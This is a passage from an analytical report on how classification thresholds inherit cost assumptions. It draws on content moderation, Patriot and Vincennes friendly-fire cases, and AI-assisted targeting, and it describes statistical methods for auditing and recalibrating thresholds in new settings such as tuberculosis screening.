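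Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, graphic violence on Facebook rose from 6–7 to about 9 in every 10,000 content views, and bullying and harassment rose from 6–7 to 7–8. These changes are consistent with a higher threshold, which should produce fewer false positives and more missed violations, although Meta attributed part of both increases to a surge of violating posts in March.

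These figures can't show whether the trade-off was worthwhile. Meta reported the fall in mistakes as a percentage and the missed content as a share of views, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many more harmful posts it missed for each wrongful removal it avoided. It also loosened some of its rules on hateful conduct in the same month. Posts that the new rules allow no longer count as misses, so the amount of missed hate speech could appear stable partly because the definition changed.

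The Oversight Board has also criticised Meta for missing content. In April 2025, it ruled that Meta should have removed three posts supporting anti-immigrant riots in Britain in summer 2024, and said the company had been too slow to activate its crisis measures. The posts predate the January 2025 change, so they aren't evidence of its effects, but the case shows that an ordinary setting can stay in place too long after an emergency begins.

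Automated tools have decided appeals about missed content as well as wrongful removals. In the Oversight Board's *Posts That Include “From the River to the Sea”* (2024), users wanted Meta to take down three posts containing a pro-Palestinian slogan that some people understand as a call to destroy Israel. Automated tools closed all their appeals without human review. The Board agreed that the posts could stay up, but it said that outsiders had little ability to assess how much antisemitic, Islamophobic and other hateful content was on Meta's platforms. It urged Meta to track how often content attacked people for characteristics such as their religion.

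In its final update on an independent review of its conduct in Israel and Palestine, Meta (2025) reports that since November 2024 it has sent potentially serious violations in Arabic to moderators who are likely to understand the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce mistakes, but the update gives no error rates from before or after the change. Meta also says it will take no further action on tracking which groups attacks target, because of limited resources and other priorities. An overall figure for hate speech could therefore stay level while attacks on one group increased.

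## Case reports from military systems

Meta publishes totals but seldom the details of a single decision. After a disaster, armed forces may publish a second-by-second reconstruction of one decision, but they tend to keep secret how often the same system handled similar cases correctly.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, and it engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended. Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members.

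The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, when a crew has no time to examine each target. In Iraq, however, there were nine missile engagements and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is a false-positive rate of 1 in 20,500, or about 0.005%. The table compares Iraq with a hypothetical heavy attack of 500 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, on the assumption that Patriot fires at every real missile.

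| Friendly flights engaged by mistake | Heavy attack: friendly aircraft engaged | Heavy attack: engagements against real missiles | Iraq: friendly aircraft engaged | Iraq: engagements against real missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 99.8% | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 20,500 (the actual rate in Iraq) | 0.05 | 99.99% | 2 | 82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | over 99.99% | 0.4 | 96% |

At the actual rate, a commander under heavy attack would probably never see a mistake. Even at a fifth of that rate, the flights over Iraq would have had about a one in three chance of at least one mistake.

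The error rate per sighting was lower still, because several batteries could track the same aircraft. If each of the 60 or so batteries had seen every flight once, they would have made about 2.5 million sightings, and two errors would be a rate of less than one in a million. Testers could hardly have ruled out such a rate in advance, because they would have needed about 3 million error-free trials to be 95% confident that errors were rarer than one in a million.

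The same two mistakes look far worse in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army review of human performance that counts 11 engagements by American units. Two of them, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft, so the positive predictive value was 82%. With only 11 engagements, the underlying share of friendly hits could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. A positive predictive value of 82% would be outstanding for a sepsis alert, but a false sepsis alert leads to a needless blood test, which does far less harm than a missile hitting a friendly aircraft.

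### Where Patriot's settings came from

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria for that class were very broad because they were based on the many such missiles available worldwide. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

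McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, suggests that Patriot's criteria for classifying missiles were so broad because the Army stations batteries all over the world, and each has to recognise missiles with very different flight paths. Broad criteria work like a low threshold, and wherever the enemy lacks most of those missiles, the extra breadth adds false positives without detecting any more real missiles. All nine of Patriot's real targets in Iraq were ballistic missiles, so the only supposed anti-radiation missile it engaged was the Tornado, whose crew were killed.

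The rules behind Patriot's automatic mode may come from an older system. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the psychologist who had led the Army review recalls asking an engineer at the main contractor where Patriot's rules for engaging targets came from. The engineer replied that they were adapted from Safeguard, a system built in the 1970s to destroy nuclear warheads at the edge of space. A missed warhead could have destroyed a city, and friendly aircraft don't fly that high, so it made sense for Safeguard to fire readily. Patriot operates in the crowded airspace below, where misclassification is much more likely.

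This is the closest thing in the public record to a documented case of an inherited cost asymmetry in a weapon. However, the evidence is one remark by one engineer, and Hawley doesn't say how much of Safeguard's logic was still in use by 2003. Hawley also has a stake in this account, because he had been warning the Army about automation since 1992.

When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. Later upgrades allowed Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to control each step, and crews switched to automatic during the 1991 Gulf War. According to Hawley, the apparent success made the Army complacent, and it kept relying on the mode. Crews therefore began using the old logic regularly years after the transfer, when Patriot's mission changed.

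The automatic mode explains the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado shootdown. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and launched the missile themselves. After that accident, commanders kept launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before firing. When radar later appeared to show a ballistic missile, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed the F/A-18. The commanders had added a precaution without changing the system itself, and the officer either did not know or forgot that a routine order would now let the launchers fire.

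It is unclear what the system had detected. In 2007 Hawley wrote that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Ten years later he wrote that radar interference had produced a track that matched no real object, and that the interceptor's seeker then found the aircraft by chance. If the second account is right, Patriot still raised a false positive, but tighter rules for telling aircraft from missiles might not have prevented it.

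### Other causes, and the repairs

The Defense Science Board put two other failings ahead of Patriot's operating protocol. One was the electronic system for identifying friend or foe (IFF), which sends an aircraft a coded signal and checks for a coded reply. This system had already performed badly in many training exercises. The other was poor shared awareness, because air-defence units could not reliably combine data from their different sensors.

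Identification and communications problems both contributed to the Tornado's loss. The aircraft did not respond to the encrypted identification signal, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not show. Nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler signal to which all coalition aircraft could respond. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

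The official accounts give these causes different weights. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, an American news release from 2004, reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder. The British inquiry listed eight contributing factors, including the missile criteria, the crew's training and the aircraft's route.

There may be no right way to divide the blame between the IFF failures and the missile criteria. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 1 in 100 friendly flights fails to answer the IFF question and 1 in 100 matches the missile criteria at some point. If these events are independent, 1 flight in 10,000 does both, or about four in 41,000. Making IFF failures ten times rarer would cut the four to 0.4, and so would tightening the criteria so that a tenth as many friendly flights match them. Each remedy alone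 would remove 90% of the danger, so the two shares add up to 180%. The same difficulty arises whenever an accident requires several failures at once.

The crew was supposed to be a further check, but the Army's practices had weakened it. Hawley found that prewar tests had revealed Patriot's tendency to misclassify targets, but that neither software upgrades nor training had fully fixed the problem. Training stressed routine drills, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had waited before firing on the Tornado, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

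Some of the proposed repairs would make friendly aircraft easier to tell from missiles, which would reduce attacks on friendly aircraft without letting more missiles through. The Defense Science Board wanted a working IFF system and safe corridors for returning aircraft, and the Royal Air Force's commander wanted every aircraft to test its IFF after take-off. The Board also called for more operator control, and Hawley called for more expert crews. More human control takes time, which is scarce in a heavy attack.

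The Air Force's immediate response went much further. After the second shootdown, it barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. Commanders had gone from one extreme operating point to the other within weeks, and the Board expected future wars to combine missile and aircraft attacks, which neither extreme would suit.

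### The Vincennes and the airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, which combines radar tracking, displays and missile control. The official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), found that Aegis "functioned as designed". Aegis recorded an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

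Aegis had no threshold for classifying an aircraft as hostile, so no such threshold could have been set wrongly. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft. The crew had to make that judgement while the ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. Fogarty and the Navy medical officers who advised him thought that one operator, convinced the aircraft was an F-14, had unconsciously fitted the data to that belief.

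The equipment did make mistakes easier. The F-14 report began with a brief military IFF signal, which probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airfield that Flight 655 had just left. The device that read such signals did not follow a selected aircraft automatically, and the operator left it pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude. Both faults concern how information reached people, not the weighting of errors.

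The better argument for an inherited assumption concerns the Navy's identification procedures. An operator labelled the aircraft "unknown-assumed enemy" as it crossed the Iranian coast, following a rule that is redacted in the public version of the inquiry. Fogarty judged that the Navy's tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft were "designed primarily for the open ocean environment". Far out at sea, airliners seldom climb out of a nearby airport towards a warship, and the crew has more time to identify an aircraft. In the Gulf, civilian air routes covered at least half of the navigable water, and at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one control centre in a single week. Presuming that an unknown aircraft was hostile could therefore be badly wrong in the Gulf, even if it was reasonable in the open ocean.

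But the captain also had local reasons for suspicion. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft, and had sent up fighters from there during a battle in April. Intelligence reports had also warned of an attack that weekend. The weekly traffic figures therefore understate the danger that morning. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the USS Stark in 1987, the Navy had revised its rules and stressed to captains that they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. This reflected a recent and deliberate judgement, made specifically for the Gulf, about how harmful it would be to miss a real attack.

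The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether the crew's misreading mattered. Crowe believed that without the F-14 report, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. General Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the false report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. If Crowe was right, the default label would probably have led even a crew that read every screen correctly to shoot down the airliner.

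The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft and judged it harmless, partly because it emitted no radar signals and partly because he doubted that an F-14 could do much harm to a ship. The Navy's assumptions evidently allowed a different conclusion, although the comparison is rough because the aircraft was not flying towards Sides and Sides was not in the gun battle. On balance, the Vincennes crew's misreading of correct data is a better documented cause than the open-ocean assumptions, which probably made the misreading more dangerous, though no one tested that.

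One of Fogarty's recommendations would have kept the presumption of hostility and made civilians responsible for avoiding it. He wanted the United States to tell Iran that the Navy would consider aircraft crossing the Gulf to or from Iran non-threatening only if they flew above 25,000 feet. Flight 655, on a short trip to Dubai, had an assigned altitude of 14,000 feet. Crist rejected the proposed message because the international aviation authorities were already dealing with the matter.

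### Project Maven in Somalia

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find people, vehicles and other objects in images from drones and other sensors. It reached American forces in Somalia in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, compares the two years before that date with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, which cover strikes that Airwars attributes to American forces. The last two rows are derived from these counts.

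| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Deaths expected at the earlier rate per strike | 25 | 60 |

The increase in the number of strikes would by itself account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rest reflect more deaths per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain, because the reported fractions correspond to roughly 9 of 64 strikes and just over 30 of 153, a difference that chance could easily produce.

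Changes in the strike rules could explain much, perhaps all, of the increase. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Just Security's *Breaking the Silence on Civilian Casualties from U.S. Air Strikes in Somalia* reports that this loosened an earlier requirement of "near certainty" about the target. The old rules had also required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) reports that the number of strikes rose dramatically after Trump's directive.

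These rules set a decision threshold. If near certainty means 99%, the threshold implies that a wrongful strike is 99 times as bad as letting a real target go. At 90%, the ratio falls to 9. People in Washington changed the threshold openly enough for outsiders to know about it, so any harm that followed came from a new judgement about costs rather than an inherited one.

A better comparison would split the first period at March 2017. If harm per strike rose then and stayed level when Maven arrived, the rules would be the more likely cause. A second jump in December would suggest that Maven contributed, but would not prove it. The published figures are not broken down this way, and the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used AI. Shabibi acknowledges the other changes and concludes only that there is no evidence for the claim that Maven reduced harm. Palantir, which makes the software platform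 now at the centre of Maven, told the investigators that its technology is critical to protecting civilians.

Somalia is also an awkward example of redeployment, because Maven's developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. According to Bot Mutiny, Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* says the first models' detection accuracy in unfamiliar terrain was below 30%, and sometimes below 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia. They also don't separate missed objects from false detections, so nobody can derive an operating point from them.

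During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts a survivor's statement that he and the two friends killed in the strike were farm labourers on their way home. The American military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the detector correctly identified a vehicle, and the error was in treating it as hostile.

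In the other case, The Intercept (2023) published a Pentagon inquiry into a 2018 strike in Somalia that killed a woman and a child. The inquiry found that the attackers, who had mistaken the two for a man, had followed standard procedures under the loosened rules. The strike happened after Maven's arrival, so a before-and-after count would include it in Maven's period, even though the published findings describe a human mistake.

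### Lavender and the war in Iran

The most quoted error rate for a targeting system is about 10%, for Israel's Lavender. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported it in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, who also told him that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The army had reportedly checked a sample of several hundred names before approving wide use. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

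If the sources are right, the 10% is the share of marked people who were not militants, or about 3,700 people if the rate held for the whole list. It doesn't measure how many militants the system missed. It is also an average, and people near the top of a ranked list are more likely to be militants than those just above the cut-off. The army could therefore have accepted much weaker evidence against the last names than "90%" suggests.

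One officer told Abraham that the number of names kept changing depending on where the army set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. Lavender is therefore a clearer case of a threshold that people kept adjusting than of an inherited one. A broader definition could also change what the 10% meant, because a police officer might count as an error under one definition and as correct under another.

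In 2026 American forces used Maven in Iran together with a commercial language model. The model's developer trained it mainly for other customers, so an inherited default is plausible. The tests of refusals on military questions show that such defaults can differ greatly between models, but they don't measure how readily a model recommends a target. No public figures show how often this model's suggestions in Iran were wrong or how often officers rejected them.

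One analysis blames outdated data for the strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran. If that is correct, the strike is not an example of an inherited threshold, because a record that wrongly lists a school as a military site will mislead a planner or a model at any cost ratio. Similarly, an obsolete entry in Meta's image banks led to the removal of posts that the company had come to allow. The remedy would be to recheck the record before a strike. This explanation also leaves open whether Maven or the language model contributed, since outdated data can mislead people without AI.

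### Which mistakes reach the public

These cases make the mechanism plausible. In Patriot's case, an inquiry found that the system's broad criteria did not fit the setting where it was used and connected them to two deaths. But investigators examine such cases because something has gone wrong. If an army installs an old system in a new theatre and it works, nobody publishes a report on its thresholds, so these cases can't show how often reuse leads to disaster. Near misses could help, but Hawley had only anecdotes of close calls from the 1991 war.

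Much of the missing information exists but is not public. The full Defense Science Board report is classified, and the public file on the Vincennes omits the rules of engagement. An auditor estimating how often a targeting system errs would need to know how many objects it scored, how many it flagged, how many of those flags officers rejected and what later investigation found. An armed force could give these counts to a cleared auditor without publishing the thresholds, which an enemy might exploit.

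Secrecy also affects which mistakes come to light. The Tornado belonged to an ally that held its own inquiry, recovered the wreckage and exchanged evidence with the US Army. The survivor of the strike in Syria had to rely on a military that rejected his claim and never released the results of its second review. The public record is therefore much more detailed for mistakes that kill allied servicemen than for those that kill civilians on the ground.

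## Methods for finding and testing inherited assumptions

British investigators worked out where Patriot's missile criteria had come from only after the Tornado's crew had died. An organisation about to reuse a model can find out where its threshold came from before doing so, then test whether it suits the new setting. The table lists the steps of this audit in order.

| Step | Data | Labour | Access |
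|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the threshold | Manuals, validation studies, contracts | Reading and correspondence | A supplier willing to answer |
| Calculate the implied cost ratio | Error rates at and near the threshold, and a base rate | Arithmetic, then a discussion with the people who bear the costs | Scores (flags alone give only a range) |
| Estimate the new base rate | Local records, or many unlabelled cases | Some statistics, and a labelled sample as a check | Flags are enough |
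| Run the model silently and recalibrate | Local cases with confirmed outcomes, including unflagged ones | Weeks to years of testing or follow-up | Scores, and a way to change the threshold |
| Test how a language model handles costs | A few hundred realistic cases | Thousands of automated prompts | Permission to send prompts |
| Monitor after updates | Stored reference cases and routine counts | Light but permanent | Version numbers and notice of changes |

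### Tracing the threshold

The auditor first asks who chose the threshold, what data they used, how common positives were in those data and how bad each type of error was assumed to be. The last question often has no answer because many popular rules for choosing a threshold don't use error costs. For example, a supplier may have matched a radiologist's sensitivity, maximised the Youden index or kept the software default of 0.5. The rule is still worth recording because the resulting operating point implies a cost ratio at any given base rate.

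Programs that do the same job can differ a lot in whether they come with a threshold and how it can be changed. WHO's 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, notes that many programs for finding tuberculosis on chest X-rays come without a recommended threshold. Creswell, Vo and colleagues (2023) report in *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software* that some products have a default, which users can change with the manufacturer's help. The Stop TB Partnership's training course for screening programmes, *Introduction to Threshold Selection*, teaches that only the manufacturer can change the number inside the software. An auditor should therefore also find out who can change the threshold and how long that takes.

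Sometimes auditors can't find out where a number came from. The supplier may refuse to answer, the engineer who chose the number may have left, or, with a language model, nobody may ever have chosen one. The audit can still continue, because the other steps don't depend on anyone's memory.

### The cost ratio implied by an operating point

Lowering a threshold slightly raises both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. The ratio of the two increases is m, the slope at that point of the ROC curve, which plots one rate against the other. At the best threshold, the harm avoided by catching a few more positives exactly equals the harm done by flagging a few more negatives:

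$$\pi\cdot\Delta\text{TPR}\cdot C_{FN} = (1-\pi)\cdot\Delta\text{FPR}\cdot C_{FP}$$

Since m is ΔTPR/ΔFPR, this rearranges to

$$\frac{C_{FN}}{C_{FP}} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi\, m}$$

Liu and colleagues solve the same relation for the slope in their study of diabetes risk. An auditor can instead start with the threshold in use and solve for the cost ratio that would make that threshold the best choice.

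At the specialist clinic in the worked example, the slope at the threshold is 1. With a base rate of 10%, the implied ratio is 9, as the clinic intended. If a health service keeps the same threshold for mass screening, where the base rate is 0.1%, the implied ratio is 999, so the service is acting as if one missed case were as bad as 999 false alarms.

Somebody then has to say whether they would defend that figure. A doctor might if a false alarm means a second blood test, but hardly anyone would if it means a risky biopsy. The people affected by the errors can also be asked. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* describes a survey of how many false positives people would accept for better detection of bowel cancer. The survey was a discrete choice experiment, which infers how people value things from the options they pick. The paper also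 notes that few studies have quantified such error costs, so a hospital may have to ask its own patients.

*Meta-analysis of diagnostic cell-free circulating microRNAs for breast cancer detection* derives an implicit cost ratio for each study it covers, assuming that the study's researchers balanced the two errors deliberately or by intuition. That assumption is doubtful for an inherited threshold. A ratio of 999 describes how the system behaves, but it may not match anyone's view of how costly the two errors are relative to each other.

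The slope can also be hard to measure. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, the average radiologist judged 2.26% of examinations abnormal, which is close to the point where the steep curve of detected cancers levels off. Near a bend like this, a small error in locating the operating point greatly changes the slope, and therefore the implied ratio.

A product that returns only flags has no visible curve, but counts still give a range for the cost ratio. Acting on the flags beats ignoring them only if the ratio is at least the number of false flags per true flag. In the mass-screening example, that is 999 divided by 9, or 111. Acting on the flags beats flagging everybody only if the ratio is at most the number of correctly unflagged people per missed case, which is 8,991 in the same example. The lower limit is more practical because it can be calculated without knowing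 how many cases were missed. In Houston, 7.6% of the sepsis alerts were correct within the six-hour window, so a hospital that acts on them is treating a missed case as at least 12 times as bad as a false alert.

### Estimating the base rate without labels

The implied ratio is only as accurate as the base rate used to calculate it. Local records or a labelled random sample are the safest sources for that rate, but labelling is slow and expensive, so statisticians have looked for ways to estimate the rate without labels.

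Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, proposed a method that needs only the model's predictions. If q is the share of new cases that the model flags, then q = TPR × π′ + FPR × (1 − π′), where π′ is the new base rate. Solving for π′ gives

$$\pi' = \frac{q-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

The two error rates come from the old setting. The model can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as it flags positives and negatives at different rates. With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations, which *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) sets out.

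In the mass-screening example, the model flags 1,008 of 10,000 people, or 10.08%. The formula gives (0.1008 − 0.10)/0.8, which is the correct base rate of 0.1%. In practice, the estimate would rarely be this accurate. With 10,000 people, chance variation gives it a margin of about ±0.7 percentage points, seven times the base rate. If the false-positive rate in the new population were 11% instead of 10%, the estimate would be 1.35%, more than 13 times too high. In the earlier general practice example, where the disease was milder and other complaints confused the model, the formula would have given 13.5% when the true figure was 2%.

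*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) identifies a second main approach, expectation-maximisation. The auditor guesses a base rate, corrects every score for it with the base-rate formula, averages the corrected scores to get a better guess, and repeats until the figure settles. This uses more of the information in the scores, but the scores must be well calibrated at the start. Zhang's refinement consistently beat expectation-maximisation on two standard collections of small images.

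All these methods assume that positives and negatives each look the same as they did in the old setting. Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, adds that the classes must look different enough from one another for the problem to have a single answer. An auditor without labels can't fully check the first assumption. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a related limit for classifiers that list every plausible label for a case. They construct two possible new settings that share the same labelled data from the old setting and the same unlabelled new cases, but need different thresholds because different cases are the true positives. Any rule that uses no new labels must behave identically in both, however many unlabelled cases it uses.

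Their remedy is a labelled audit in the new setting. Suppose there are two classes and the auditor wants 95% confidence that the list includes the right label for at least 90% of the cases in each. By their formula, the audit needs at least 42 labelled cases of each class to produce a usable threshold. At a base rate of 0.1%, finding 42 positives by random sampling would take about 42,000 people. Halving the permitted error in the threshold roughly quadruples the number of labels needed.

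The proof concerns the worst case, and Han and colleagues say that methods without labels can work when something is known about how the settings differ. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents MOVAL, a method that estimates a model's performance from its confidence on unlabelled cases. MOVAL handles a changed base rate fairly well, but it relies on a setting learned from the old data, which the paper calls "an assumption, not a guarantee". Estimates like these can warn of a problem without new labels, but a site that uses one to reset a threshold should still label some of its own cases.

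### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, or shadow mode, the model scores real cases at the new site but nobody acts on the results. One chest X-ray system ran this way before going live, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. Radiologists and other clinicians did not see its output, and the project team used the findings to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, reports that silent trials differ widely in method and that no formal guidance exists for them. A site therefore has to decide for itself, preferably in advance, how long the trial will last and what result would make it change the threshold.

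A silent trial shows almost immediately how many people the model flags. Missed cases are harder to count, because the site has to find out what happened to people the model didn't flag. Creswell and colleagues describe a shortcut for tuberculosis programmes, in which radiologists read the same X-rays as the software and everyone flagged by either gives a sputum sample. If none of the people flagged only by the radiologists has tuberculosis, the software is catching at least as many cases as the radiologists. But this comparison can't detect cases that both missed.

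The more reliable remedy is to check a random sample of unflagged cases. This is fairly quick in content moderation, where a trained reader can label a post in a minute. The sample provides an estimate of the false omission rate, which Messoudi and Mansar use as their measure of risk. Suppose 1% of posts are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of harmless posts. A sample of 3,000 unflagged posts would then contain about 3 harmful ones. If the filter caught only 80%, the sample would contain about 7. Chance could easily produce 7 when the expected number is 3, so even 3,000 labels would not reliably distinguish the two filters.

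Checking calibration takes large samples for the same reason. Riley and colleagues, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, warn that many studies testing models on new data are too small to be reliable. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, extend the sample size calculations to models used with a threshold. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a study of complications after ovarian cancer surgery, gives an example. To estimate the ratio of observed to predicted events to within about 10%, a hospital would need 385 patients if half of them had the complication, 1,538 if a fifth did and 18,839 if 2% did. At a complication rate of 0.1%, the same formula gives about 384,000 patients.

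### Four ways to set a tuberculosis threshold

Tuberculosis programmes have the most explicit guidance on local recalibration. The Stop TB Partnership describes four strategies, which differ mainly in how much local data they use.

| Strategy | How staff set the threshold | Local data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set and forget | Take it from the supplier, a published study or past experience, and keep it | None | Assumes the software works equally well in the new population |
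| Reactive adjustment | Move it in small steps when something goes wrong, such as too few positive tests | Scores and test results from routine work | Has no statistical method and relies on staff noticing the problem |
| Iterative calibration | Start with a provisional value and analyse results in rounds until they meet a chosen target | The same, with tests below the threshold optional | Needs a skilled analyst, and can't measure sensitivity if only flagged people have tests |
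| Full calibration study | Test every participant in a research study, then choose | A test result for everyone | Needs a very large sample where the disease is rare |

According to the course, the assumption behind "set and forget" is unlikely to hold, but the strategy is an acceptable compromise for programmes that lack the resources for a better one. This strategy leaves an inherited cost asymmetry in place.

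WHO's toolkit supports the full study with a research protocol and an online tool that calculates, for every possible threshold, how many people the software would wrongly flag or miss and what the follow-up tests would cost. A manager can therefore see the consequences of different cost ratios without having to specify one.

The obstacle is the number of people a programme would have to screen. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, it needs 138 confirmed cases. Finding them would mean screening 27,600 people if 500 in every 100,000 had tuberculosis, or 69,000 if 200 did. Even then, the margin would run from 85% to 95%, so the software might miss anywhere from 5 to 15 cases in every 100. Creswell and colleagues consider such studies impractical for many programmes, partly because staff would have to repeat them whenever the software or the population changed.

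A case-control study is much smaller, with 138 people known to have tuberculosis and 138 known not to, all taken from existing records. Those records may not represent the people the programme will screen. Clinic patients, for instance, may be sicker and easier to detect. The maker of CAD4TB offers some buyers a small study with the same risk, using up to 100 X-rays that show tuberculosis and 100 normal ones. With 100 tuberculosis cases, a sensitivity estimate of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Because the normal X-rays leave out people with other lung diseases, who cause many of the false alarms, the study may suggest a threshold that flags too many people in actual screening.

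### The Manila programme

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* describes how the Manila team set a starting threshold by a method between a full study and guesswork. They used 641 X-rays taken before the software arrived. Radiologists had referred 224 of the people X-rayed, or 35%, for a laboratory test. Staff ran the X-rays through CAD4TB, ranked the scores and found that the 224th highest was 27.03. They set the starting threshold slightly lower, at 25, to favour catching cases.

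This method deliberately carries over the radiologists' referral rate so that little would change for the laboratory and the staff. The software may still refer different people, and the method also carries over whatever balance of errors the radiologists had struck. The laboratory could handle 30 referrals a day from up to 87 people screened, which happened to set almost the same limit. The project later bought two more testing machines, which shows that a capacity limit can be a budget decision.

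The staff waited nearly eight months after the early move to a threshold of 28, then looked at test results by score. Only 1.5% of people scoring 28 to 31 had tested positive, compared with 3.5% of those scoring 32 to 35. Some staff had resisted any loss of sensitivity, but after seeing these figures they agreed to raise the threshold to 32. On the data collected so far, the change would have saved 402 tests and missed 7 of 340 cases. The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have saved 1,579 tests and missed 88 cases, which the team found unacceptable.

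The team never stated how much worse they considered a missed case than a needless test, but their choices imply a range. Raising the threshold from 28 to 32 missed 7 more cases and avoided 395 needless tests, so they were treating a missed case as at most 56 times as bad as a needless test. Raising it again to 38 would have missed another 14 cases and avoided another 431 needless tests. If they also preferred 32 to 38, they were treating a missed case as at least 31 times as bad. A health department can discuss a range of 31 to 56, but it is less precise than it looks. The upper figure is based on only 7 cases and could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 130.

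The programme found 633 cases in a year, but the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it whether this approach is better than a simpler one. The share of screened people with a positive test fell from 4.9% to 4.2% after the last change. Losing 2% of cases would have lowered it only to 4.8%, so most of the fall must come from chance or from differences in who came for screening.

The larger weakness is that people below the threshold had a test only if they reported symptoms or a radiologist referred them. This could miss cases, because a national survey in 2016 had found that 26% of Filipinos with tuberculosis had no symptoms. The reported sensitivities of 96% at a threshold of 28 and 97% at 32 can't both describe the same people, because raising a threshold never catches more cases. One staff member told the interviewers that they would like to test people below the threshold,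 but that it "uses resources, so maybe not". The team would have learned more about missed cases by testing even a small random sample of people below the threshold than by further analysing those above it.

### Testing a language model by prompt

A language model often has no score to recalibrate, but an auditor can learn a lot by asking it the same questions under different conditions. The experiments on error trade-offs can serve as tests, and most need only the model's text answers.

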